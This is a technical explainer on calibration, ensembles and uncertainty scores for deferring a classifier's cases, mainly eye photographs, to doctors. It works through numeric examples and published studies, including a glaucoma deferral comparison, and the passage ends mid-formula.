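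Ties can also come from missing data. *MoVa* (2025), which uses language models to label moral values in text, looks for the opposite label among the 20 most likely next tokens. If that label isn't there, the chosen label gets a probability of exactly 1. Switching to log-odds can't separate these cases, because the output doesn't include the opposite label's probability.

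## Does calibrating the probabilities improve deferral?

Calibration helps whenever a clinic compares the classifier's predicted error with a price or with a doctor's error rate. If the clinic has a fixed number of reviews, calibration helps only by changing how cases rank for review. Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, never changes that ranking for a yes-or-no classifier.

A model can be well calibrated but bad at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be correct, or the reverse. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence is the same for every case, it can't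 help anyone find the mistakes. The second is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but an investor who ignores every prediction with a confidence of 0.4 makes no mistakes.

### Three ways to correct a probability

The usual methods leave the network alone and correct its output, using labelled cases that it did not train on.

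Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every case by the same positive number T:

1. Staff convert each m(x) to log-odds, z = ln(m/(1 - m)).
2. They try different values of T, converting z/T back to a probability each time.
3. They keep the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the labelled cases, and use it for all new patients.

Suppose a network gives every labelled photograph a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and its answers are right 75% of the time. Its log-odds are ln 9 or -ln 9, and the log loss is lowest when they shrink to ln 3 or -ln 3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the temperature T is 2. Dividing the log-odds by 2 also turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.91.

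Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, and staff choose both a and b to minimize the log loss. With b = 0 and a positive a, it is the same as temperature scaling. Adding b corrects a bias towards one label. For example, if half the training photographs showed disease but only 10% of the clinic's patients have it, the network's odds may be nine times too high. The right b is then -ln 9, or about -2.2, and a predicted probability of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

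Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as m(x) rises. Staff list the labels of the labelled cases in order of m(x). Wherever a higher value in the list comes just before a lower one, they replace both with their average, and they repeat this until the list never falls. If six photographs have m(x) values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, only the second and third labels are out of order, so the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Six photographs are far too few, as the three probabilities of exactly 1 suggest, but the method typically produces ties like these.

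### Which corrections change the queue?

To see why temperature scaling leaves the queue alone, write the variance score in terms of the log-odds:

m(1 - m) = 1/(e^z + 2 + e^(-z)).

The denominator is the same for z and -z and grows as z moves away from zero, so the case with the smaller |z| always has the higher variance score. Temperature scaling replaces |z| with |z|/T. If |z₁| < |z₂|, then |z₁|/T < |z₂|/T for any positive T, so the order of the scores is unchanged.

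A clinic that can review 100 photographs therefore sends the same 100 to its doctors before and after temperature scaling. The sign of z doesn't change either, so with a decision threshold of 0.5 the classifier gives the same answers on the rest. The only exception is that scaling can separate cases that rounding had tied.

Adding a constant to the log-odds can change the order of the queue. Two photographs with log-odds of 1.0 and -1.5 have variance scores of 0.197 and 0.149, so the first is ahead. Adding 1 to both log-odds gives 2.0 and -0.5. The scores become 0.105 and 0.235, and the second photograph moves ahead.

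The correction kept the photographs in order of m(x) but changed which ones are near 0.5. Isotonic regression can do the same. In the six-photograph example, the photograph at 0.2 starts with a lower score than the one at 0.6 (0.16 against 0.24) but ends with a higher one (0.25 against 0).

Platt scaling can improve the queue if the network's probabilities are biased towards one label. In the clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the uncorrected queue starts with photographs that have an m(x) of 0.5, but their true probability of disease is only 0.1. The photographs whose true probability is 0.5 have an m(x) of 0.9.

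Temperature scaling can also change which cases a clinic defers under a fixed budget if the clinic ranks them by expected cost instead of variance. Suppose a missed patient costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. A photograph at 0.02 has an expected cost of 0.18 and one at 0.8 has an expected cost of 0.2, so the clinic defers the one at 0.8 first. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.125 and 0.667, the expected costs become 0.875 and 0.333, and the order reverses.

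### More than two classes

With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs, whose raw outputs for three classes are (-2, -3, -3) and (0, -0.1, -3). At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the second input is more doubtful. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the first input is more doubtful. The order changes because raising the temperature strengthens weak alternatives to the top class the most, and the first input has two weak alternatives, while the second has one strong and one very weak.

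This affects the eye clinic because its network has five grades, and m(x) is the sum of the probabilities of three of them. If staff scale the five raw outputs and then add up the probabilities, a very high temperature pushes each grade's probability towards 0.2 and m(x) towards 0.6, not 0.5. Staff can be sure of keeping the same queue if they calculate m(x) first and then scale its log-odds.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

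Findings on many-class image networks appear to conflict on whether calibration helps. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that popular calibration methods often made it harder to find a network's mistakes. Most of these methods change how the network learns. For example, mixup trains it on blends of two images, and label smoothing lowers the target for the right class to slightly below 1. The table shows results for one network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

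| Training method | AUC for finding errors | Mistakes accepted when 95% of correct answers are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 45.9% |

Mixup cut this network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.1 to 3.0 percentage points, and focal loss cut it to 1.6, but neither raised the AUC. Label smoothing lowered the AUC the most. It made the network less confident in its correct answers, so their confidence scores overlapped more with those of its mistakes.

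The last column suggests that how much label smoothing harms deferral depends on how many cases a team can review. A team that sends only 5% of the correct answers to people would miss about the same share of mistakes with label smoothing as with ordinary training. Most of the fall in AUC must come from cases ranked lower for review, which matter only to a team that can review more.

Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling. It made the ranking slightly worse when they chose the temperature on separate validation images, and barely improved it even when they used the test images for that choice. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many calibration methods, along with methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, make mistakes harder to detect.

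By contrast, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking of errors in the 523 networks they tested, which sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. But the ranking tended to get worse in networks that had been overconfident (those given a T above 1). This may explain part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who set out to study overconfidence. Overconfidence is also the usual reason for calibrating a network, so temperature scaling may worsen the order of a queue in the cases where people are most likely to use it.

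Temperature scaling does not change the order in which a yes-or-no classifier's cases are deferred. Results on training methods are more relevant because a new training method produces a different network, which can change that order. On news comments, focal loss also made the moderation models worse at ranking their errors.

Another remedy from ImageNet can't work with two classes. Cattelan and Silva (2023) studied 84 classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, including an accurate one whose error rate never fell below 5% however many cases it rejected. After they adjusted its confidence score, it could accept 55.3% of images with an error rate of 2%. Their preferred method subtracts the average of an image's raw outputs from each output, divides the results by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest as the confidence score. With two classes, subtracting the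 average leaves two numbers of equal size and opposite sign, such as 3 and -3, so dividing by their size gives every case the same score.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot argue that the effect of calibration depends on whether the method changes the ranking of cases. They compare each classifier with a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier is right on 90% of photographs, a clinic with a perfect ordering could automate any share up to 90% without a mistake. If it automated 95%, its best possible accuracy would be 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%. The gap is the best possible accuracy minus the accuracy the clinic actually gets. With this classifier, a clinic that automates 80% of photographs and is right on 97% of them has a gap of 3 percentage points.

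They trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise in the labels. If identical photographs sometimes get different labels, no ordering can separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.
- A limited model. A small network may get photographs wrong that a better one would classify easily.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost by automating the wrong cases.
- Small samples. If staff use 400 photographs to set a cutoff that automates 80%, the true share will typically be off by about two percentage points.
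- Imperfect training and changes in the data, such as a new camera.

The list of five terms is more useful than the formula that adds them together. For a photograph with a true referral probability of 0.01 that the classifier correctly clears, the second term in the printed formula is 0.98, although a better model could gain almost nothing there. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that the terms interact, which makes it hard to say how much of a gap each one causes.

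Calibration usually leaves the ranking term unchanged. The argument for this applies to corrections of the confidence in the chosen answer, which for two classes is the larger of m and 1 - m. If the corrected confidence always rises with the original, every case keeps its place in the ranking and the clinic automates the same photographs. The argument doesn't cover the shift from 1.0 and -1.5, because that shift corrects m itself. With many classes, temperature scaling can swap two cases, but only if their top probabilities cross at some temperature between 1 and the chosen T.

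*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports the results below for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of images. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy among cases with similar confidence. The gap is how far accuracy falls below the ceiling, averaged over every possible automated share, so 0.086 means an average of 8.6 percentage points.

| Network | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, scaled | Gap, plain | Gap, scaled | Gap, ensemble |
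|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but barely reduced its gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap, partly because averaging can reorder cases. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, left the small network with a calibration error of 0.116 and a gap of 0.081. As measured by the gap, it ranked cases slightly better than the temperature-scaled network, even though its probabilities were much worse.

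No correction can close the whole gap. Rabanser and Papernot ran a version of Google's Gemma 3 language model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model's gap was 0.107 overall, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that are clear but hard. A model three times as large had an overall gap of 0.082.

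Some calibration methods worsen the order of the queue. Histogram binning groups cases with similar confidence and gives each group its observed accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of it was the best calibration method overall but lowered the AUC for finding errors in most tests. It reduces confidence to about ten values, so cases in the same group are tied and can't be ranked. A clinic can avoid this by ordering tied cases by their original scores.

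### What accurate probabilities are good for

A clinic that pays for each review will defer too few cases if its network is overconfident. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a review costs 0.15 and the reviewer is always right, so the clinic defers cases with a predicted error above 0.15. Suppose also that temperature scaling with T = 2 makes the overconfident network's probabilities accurate.

| Photographs | Predicted error before scaling | Predicted error after scaling | Deferred before scaling | Deferred after scaling |
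|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.09 | No | No |

Without the correction, the clinic pays 15 for 100 reviews and expects 42 mistakes on the other 900 photographs, but gets about 147, for a total cost of about 162. With the correction, it pays 90 for 600 reviews and gets about 37 mistakes, as predicted, for a total of about 127. With the corrected probabilities, the clinic also knows in advance that it needs enough doctors for 600 reviews, not 100.

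The four rows rank in the same order in both columns of predicted errors. So if the clinic had always planned to pay for exactly 600 reviews, temperature scaling would have changed only the clinic's forecast of the remaining mistakes.

The same calculation applies if reviews are free but doctors are wrong on 15% of the photographs in every row. The uncorrected network seems better than the doctors on 900 photographs but is better on only 400.

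### Calibration by group

A network can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about each group of patients. Suppose it gives m(x) = 0.8 to 300 photographs, 200 from an old camera and 100 from a new one. If 90% of the old camera's photographs and 60% of the new camera's need a referral, the overall share is 80%. No correction that uses only m(x) can separate the two groups, because all 300 photographs have the same value.

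A correction that also uses the camera can change the order in which photographs are deferred. It changes the probability to 0.9 for the old camera's photographs and 0.6 for the new camera's, which gives them variance scores of 0.09 and 0.24. The new camera's photographs are now deferred before a photograph whose m(x) is correctly 0.7, which has a score of 0.21. Before the correction they had a score of 0.16 and were deferred after it.

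Multicalibration extends this idea to many overlapping groups. In Rabanser and Papernot's definition, the difference between the label and m(x), multiplied by a weight, should average close to zero for every weighting in a chosen collection. Weighting every photograph equally gives an average of zero, but a weight of 1 for the new camera and 0 for the old one gives (0.6 - 0.8)/3, or about -0.067, which reveals the problem. If the average is far from zero for some weighting, a theorem they adapt implies that a separate model could predict the classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does.

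But each extra group needs its own labelled cases. With 50 labelled photographs from the new camera, an observed rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A clinic that corrects many small groups separately may add more error than it removes.

### Deferring cases with unreliable probabilities

Deferral can also be used to improve calibration. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) proposes withholding predictions whose probabilities are unreliable, instead of those whose probabilities are close to 0.5. One of its examples is a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing the risk is 30% could change the patient's care.

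Fisch and colleagues leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the selector, to accept predictions whose probabilities are calibrated as a group. For example, about 70% of accepted patients with a predicted risk of 0.7 should develop cancer. The user sets a minimum share of cases to accept, such as 80%, so the selector can't succeed by rejecting nearly everything. To prepare it for changes in the data, they train it on images distorted in various ways. On several image and lung-cancer tasks, calibration error on accepted cases, averaged over different acceptance rates, was 18–25% lower than with standard methods such as ranking by confidence.

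A selector that accepts cases with well-calibrated probabilities can accept the cases a variance queue would defer, and defer the ones it would accept. It would accept a patient at 0.5 if half of such patients develop cancer, and reject a patient at 0.99 if only 60% do. This suits a doctor who wants a risk estimate, but a clinic that needs an automatic yes or no would misclassify half of the patients accepted at 0.5.

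### Differences between groups

Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferral can widen accuracy gaps between groups. In this example, a clinic defers the least confident fifth of each group, and the network is confident in most of its mistakes on photographs from the new camera.

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 100 |
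| Mistakes before deferral | 100 | 30 |
| Mistakes among deferred photographs | 80 | 5 |
| Accuracy before deferral | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on automated photographs | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy after perfect doctors review the rest | 98% | 75% |

The gap between the two groups on automated photographs grows from 20 to almost 29 percentage points. With the doctors' corrections included, both groups are better off than before, but the gap still grows to 23 points.

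Calibrating the new camera's photographs separately would lower the classifier's confidence in them and send more of them to doctors under a shared cutoff. If the calibration uses temperature scaling, it can't change how those photographs rank against each other, and many mistakes among them have high confidence. The clinic would have to review a large share of the new camera's photographs to catch these mistakes, and those patients might wait longer for an answer. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the sources of the gap separately for each sensitive group, so that an average doesn't hide such differences.

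Unequal deferral can also be deliberate. Rabanser's thesis describes how a dishonest lender could train a model to give low confidence for a chosen group of applicants without changing its predictions. The lender could then put those applicants through burdensome checks and blame the model's uncertainty. A calibration test can expose this, because the model would be right about the group more often than its confidence implies. The test needs labelled data that cover the group. The thesis also adds a cryptographic proof that the confidence values come from the model in use.

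## What do ensembles and Bayesian methods add?

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models for the same task. The variance score of that average splits exactly into a part that measures how uncertain the individual models are and a part that measures how much their predictions differ.

### Splitting the variance score

Suppose several networks each give a photograph a probability p, and call the average of these probabilities μ. The average of the networks' own variance scores is

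average of p(1 - p) = μ - average of p².

The variance between the networks is

average of (p - μ)² = average of p² - μ².

When the two lines are added, the average of p² cancels:

μ(1 - μ) = average of p(1 - p) + average of (p - μ)².

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting variance this way for each label. The average of the members' scores estimates data uncertainty, and the variance between members estimates model uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) sums each part over the classes when there are more than two.

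All three ensembles in this table have an average prediction of 0.5.

| Members' predictions | Variance score of the average | Average of members' scores | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If every member of an ensemble outputs 0.5, the photograph may lie on the border between two grades. If half the members output 0 and half output 1, the photograph probably shows something that the training data didn't cover well. A single network's output of 0.5 doesn't distinguish these cases. Splitting the variance also separates the two coins from earlier. The fair coin has 0.25 + 0, while the coin with an unknown bias has about 0.167 + 0.083.

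A clinic can benefit from an ensemble without using the split, because disagreement among its members already moves their average towards 0.5, as in the earlier example of ten language-model runs on one comment.

Ensembling works only if the members make different mistakes. If every network has learned to treat a camera's dark rim as a sign of disease, averaging won't correct the error. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Jiménez and others, who retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known process. The usual methods captured only part of the variation between the retrained models, and none of their bias.

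### Where the spread comes from

A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, points out that this needs no special layers or loss functions. Training pushes the members to give similar answers on familiar photographs, but they can disagree on unfamiliar ones. The drawback is the extra computation, since five members need five training runs and five predictions per photograph. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which includes tests on outlining blood vessels in the retina, a five-member ensemble took about four times as long to run as a single network with Monte Carlo dropout.

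Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. Staff run the same photograph through the network 10 or 20 times, with different units off each time, and treat the outputs as an ensemble. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), on brain tumours, uses this method because it can be added to an existing network with almost no overhead. If dropout acts only just before the last layer, the computer can run all the earlier layers once and reuse the result. But then every run uses the same features, and the runs can differ only in how they weigh them.

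SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, also needs only one training run. It records the network's weights as they change during training, then uses their average and how they vary together to fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Staff then draw, say, ten sets of weights from that distribution and run each photograph through the network with each set. Every draw can change every layer, so each photograph needs ten full calculations.

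A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Predictions again come from drawing several sets of weights, here from these distributions. Training is more complicated because the network also has to learn how uncertain each weight is.

The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the method. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) measured it as mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The mean was 0.002 with ten dropout runs and 0.013 with a deep ensemble. A clinic that changes its method therefore has to choose a new cutoff. If the members are independent draws, the variance between them also grows with their number. On average, it is 80% of a very large ensemble's variance with five members and 90% with ten.

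### Which part should trigger deferral?

Chow's rule rejects a case when its expected loss is too high, but Franc and Paplham propose using expected regret instead. Regret is the learned model's loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor, which uses the true probabilities. Predicting a fair coin flip has a high expected loss but no regret, because no predictor could do better.

The model should reject a case when its expected regret exceeds the penalty for rejection. The proof is the same as for Chow's rule, with regret in place of loss.

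Under squared error, expected regret is the variance between members' predictions. When the loss counts mistakes, expected regret is the average of the members' top probabilities minus the top probability of the average prediction. For the three ensembles in the table, that difference is 0, 0.4 and 0.5.

The two versions can rank cases differently. Suppose two networks give one patient's photograph probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, and another's 0.45 and 0.6. The variance between members is 0.031 for the first patient and 0.006 for the second. But with a decision threshold of 0.5, both networks would refer the first patient, so the regret in mistakes is zero. They disagree about the second patient, for whom the regret is 0.05. As Hofman and colleagues note, the version based on mistakes is zero whenever all members choose the same label, even if their probabilities differ widely.

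The right quantity for a clinic to use depends on what its reviewers can find out. If the clinic has 100 photographs of each kind in the table, and the spread of predictions correctly describes what the true probability might be, the classifier will make an average of 50 mistakes in each group.

| Members' predictions | Mistakes avoided if the reviewer learns the true label | Mistakes avoided if an ideal reviewer sees only the photograph |
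|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 50 | 40 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 50 | 50 |

A reviewer who can order a conclusive test avoids every mistake, so the clinic should rank photographs by total uncertainty. An ideal reviewer who sees only the photograph knows the true probability but still can't predict the outcome when that probability is 50%, so the clinic should rank photographs for that reviewer by regret.

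Many doctors are somewhere in between. If a patient's history lets the doctor avoid half of the mistakes that are unavoidable from the photograph alone, a review saves half the data uncertainty plus all of the regret. A theorem by Paplhám and colleagues covers the same family of rankings. It shows that the best rule for keeping the most cases, while limiting both the average loss and the average regret on them, ranks cases by (1 - λ) × data uncertainty + λ × regret, with λ between 1/2 and 1. Total uncertainty corresponds to λ = 1/2, the doctor who resolves half the ambiguity to λ = 2/3, and regret alone to λ = 1.

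Total uncertainty is the right score to rank by when the goal is to minimize mistakes on the cases the classifier keeps. Hofman and colleagues warn that ranking by only one component of it can be misleading. For example, ranking by disagreement puts a photograph last in the queue for human review when every ensemble member gives it 0.5, even though the classifier will be wrong on half of such cases.

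So far, there is little evidence that the choice of rejection criterion makes much difference in practice. Franc and Paplham tested their rule only on artificial data, fitting noisy cubic curves in 3,000 trials. Rejecting by regret gave the lowest regret at every training-set size, as the theorem predicts. With few training examples, rejecting by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty came from the lack of data.

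Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on images that many people had labelled. They used the spread of human labels as the true probabilities, which let them calculate the actual regret. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image, the methods ranked almost the same for reducing loss as for reducing regret (a rank correlation of 0.96). On two datasets where loss and regret clearly differed, they searched for the best weighting of each method's two estimates. For the typical method, the best weighting came only 4% closer to the ideal than the better single estimate on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other. They chose the weights on the test data, so a clinic would probably gain less.

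### Disagreement about a rare class

Variance can understate how much networks disagree about a rare disease. Suppose two networks estimate one patient's probability of having the disease as 0.01 and 0.11, and another's as 0.45 and 0.55. The variance is 0.0025 for both patients, but the higher estimate is 11 times the lower one for the first patient and only about 1.2 times for the second.

The per-class score that did best in Toure and Stephens' retinal tests corrects for this. It divides each class's variance between runs by twice that class's average probability. The first patient then gets about 0.021 for "ill" and the second gets 0.0025. The formula comes from approximating mutual information, and its sum over the classes ranked 7,948 test photographs almost exactly as mutual information did (a rank correlation of 0.998). The method therefore splits a standard measure of disagreement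 between runs into one part per class, and a clinic can use only the parts for serious grades.

With a yes-or-no label, adding up the two parts gives

variance between members / (2μ(1 - μ)),

which is half the share of the variance score that comes from disagreement. This ratio is a poor guide to mistakes in general. Members at 0 and 0.02 get about the same value as members at 0.45 and 0.55, although the predicted errors are 0.01 and 0.5. If the aim is to catch missed disease, the part for "ill" is more useful than the sum.

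This score came first only with a Bayesian neural network. With Monte Carlo dropout or a five-member ensemble, the fewest serious cases were missed by a different score, which counts disagreement only when probability moves between a safe grade and a serious one. The paper concludes that the source of the spread matters at least as much as the formula.

### Objections to the split

Researchers disagree about what a measure of model uncertainty should do. Sale and colleagues favour variance partly because it satisfies a list of desirable properties that the entropy-based measures do not. One is that model uncertainty should stay the same when all the members' predictions shift by the same amount, so the patient with predictions of 0.01 and 0.11 should get the same value as the patient with predictions of 0.45 and 0.55. Toure and Stephens deliberately give up this property because it hides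 disagreement about rare diseases.

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the usual entropy split for comparing each ensemble member with the average, as if the average were the true model. When half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is 0.5, which no member predicts. Their proposed measure compares the members with each other instead.

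For squared error, measuring disagreement by comparing every pair of members gives exactly twice the variance between them. Cases keep the same ranking by disagreement, but disagreement gets twice the weight in the total. This larger total is the expected loss of a clinic that acts on one randomly chosen member's prediction, if another member is right. A clinic that acts on the average prediction should keep the original split, because averaging removes part of that loss.

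In tests on separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the pairwise measure of disagreement often helped. With Monte Carlo dropout, it raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.720. The total measure changed by at most 0.01 in any test.

It is also unclear how well the two estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Toure and Stephens checked this by replacing 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should raise data uncertainty but not model uncertainty. When they trained the whole network as a Bayesian model on CIFAR-10, a 1% rise in estimated data uncertainty changed the estimated model uncertainty by less than 0.05%. When they made only the last part of an already trained network Bayesian, the change was between 0.7% and 2%. A clinic that adds a Bayesian layer to an existing network therefore can't assume that disagreement means a lack of training data.

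*Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) treats the two kinds of uncertainty as entangled when data is limited and annotators vary, and uses total predictive variance instead of separating them.

### The glaucoma study

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Anna Wundram and Christian Baumgartner compared several of these methods directly on a deferral task. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres. They kept a tenth for testing, including roughly 300 with glaucoma.

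All the methods used the same type of image network, and the researchers showed the networks extra copies of the glaucoma images during training to make up for their rarity. They compared seven systems:

- The plain system used one network and deferred images by 1 - 2|m(x) - 0.5|, which ranks them in the same order as the variance score.
- Four systems produced ten outputs per image, using a deep ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout or a Bayesian neural network. They deferred the images with the highest variance among the ten outputs, which is only the disagreement part of the split.
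- Two systems used learned deferral, which trains a system to decide when to defer.

The table shows how well each system classified images before deferring any.

| System | AUC | Healthy eyes correct | Glaucoma eyes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.810 | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.852 | 97.6% | 49.4% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 88.5% | 64.6% |
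| Bayesian neural network | 0.799 | 95.8% | 39.0% |
| Learned deferral, one-stage | 0.836 | 85.0% | 64.3% |
| Learned deferral, two-stage | 0.818 | 98.1% | 44.2% |

Wundram and Baumgartner then measured balanced accuracy on the images that each system kept. As deferral increased, it rose for the plain system, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout. For both learned systems it rose at first and then fell, starting at about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other. Their deferral rates were hard to control, because each new rate required retraining with a different cost setting, and small changes in that setting had large effects.

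The two-stage system mostly deferred glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. The researchers treat this as an unwanted shortcut, but it isn't necessarily bad for patients. Suppose a classifier would catch 150 of 300 glaucoma cases on its own, but defers 100 of those 150 and 20 that it would have missed. It then catches only 28% of the cases it keeps, compared with 50% of all cases before. If the doctors are always right, though, the total number of cases caught rises from 150 to 170. The study didn't measure the combined result of classifier and doctor.

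The researchers added noise or blur at five levels to imitate poor photographs. On these images, SWAG deferred best and Monte Carlo dropout worst. Blur changed little for most systems. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. This result is the study's best evidence that sampling can beat a plain score.

The researchers also tried photographs from a camera not used in the original dataset. No system reached an AUC above 0.61, and the plain system scored 0.411, worse than guessing. They didn't test deferral on these photographs because the classifications were too poor, so the deferral results on altered images come entirely from artificially damaged ones.

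Uncertainty scores bunched near zero, especially for the Bayesian network, where useful cutoffs would have differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Small changes in the cutoff sometimes made a system defer every case. The bunching suggests overconfidence, but it matters less to a clinic that can review only a fixed number of cases, because the clinic needs only the order of the scores.

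The study doesn't show whether SWAG's advantage comes from better uncertainty estimates, because SWAG also started with a classifier that found many more glaucoma cases than the plain one. The sampling systems deferred images based only on disagreement between runs, so they would have kept an image that all ten runs scored 0.5. The variance score of the average prediction would have deferred that image, but the researchers didn't test that score. The results also come from a single dataset with few glaucoma cases. With 300 such cases, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the margin grows as the system defers more of them.

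### How much does averaging help?

Other comparisons show smaller or less consistent gains. In the moderation study, Kivlichan and colleagues found that averaging ten models ranked errors on Wikipedia comments no better than using one. All ten started from the same pretrained language model, which may have made their predictions too similar for averaging to help. In the mammography pilot, variance across runs worked about as well as the entropy of the average. Rabanser's ensembles of five image networks did better, narrowing the gap to a perfect ordering, while temperature scaling barely changed that gap.

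*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) added ensembles to several ways of estimating confidence in answers about images. With ensembles, the paper's own method was often the best on the larger of two datasets, but the differences between methods were much smaller than without them. Results on the smaller dataset were mixed.

Monte Carlo dropout did worst in the glaucoma study but has worked elsewhere. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports that it flagged confident but error-prone predictions from a chest X-ray classifier trained on 137,593 images. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* got better deferral decisions with test-time augmentation, which runs several slightly altered versions of an image through one unchanged network and measures how much the output varies.

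To check whether a large ensemble is worth the cost, a clinic can first train a second network, average the two networks' predictions, and compare the mistakes in the top 10% of the new queue with those in the top 10% of the old one. It should also count the mistakes left after review, because averaging may improve the predictions. If the two networks nearly always make the same confident mistakes, training more networks in the same way is unlikely to help.

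## Is it better to predict errors or disagreement directly?

A clinic can train a second model to predict how much doctors would disagree about a case, or how large the classifier's loss will be, instead of calculating a score from the classifier's output. Predicting disagreement directly had a modest advantage in a 2019 study of eye photographs. When the goal is to predict the classifier's loss, a formula that uses good probabilities usually does as well as a second model or better.

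### Disagreement between doctors

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to identify patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion. The first trains a classifier on doctors' grades and calculates a measure of spread from its output, as the variance score does. The second trains a model directly on how much the doctors disagreed about each photograph.

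Their case for the direct method assumes that doctors know things the model doesn't, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose a photograph could come from a patient with either of two equally common histories. With one history, 90% of doctors would refer the patient, and with the other, 10% would. From the photograph alone, the probability of "refer" is 0.5 and the variance score is 0.25. But among doctors who know the history, the variance of the answers is 0.09 with either history. The score therefore overstates the disagreement almost threefold, even though the classifier's probability is correct.

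In general, let p be the probability that a doctor with all the information refers the patient. It varies among patients with the same photograph x, and its average is m(x). The function p(1 - p) is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function, so

m(x)(1 - m(x)) ≥ average of p(1 - p).

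The paper's theorem has two parts. First, a direct model that has learned the average disagreement for each photograph is unbiased, because averaging within each photograph and then across photographs gives the same result as averaging over all patients at once. Second, any concave measure of spread calculated from the classifier's probabilities is too high on average if the hidden information matters.

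For a yes-or-no label, the excess for one photograph is exactly

m(x)(1 - m(x)) - average of p(1 - p) = variance of p among patients with photograph x,

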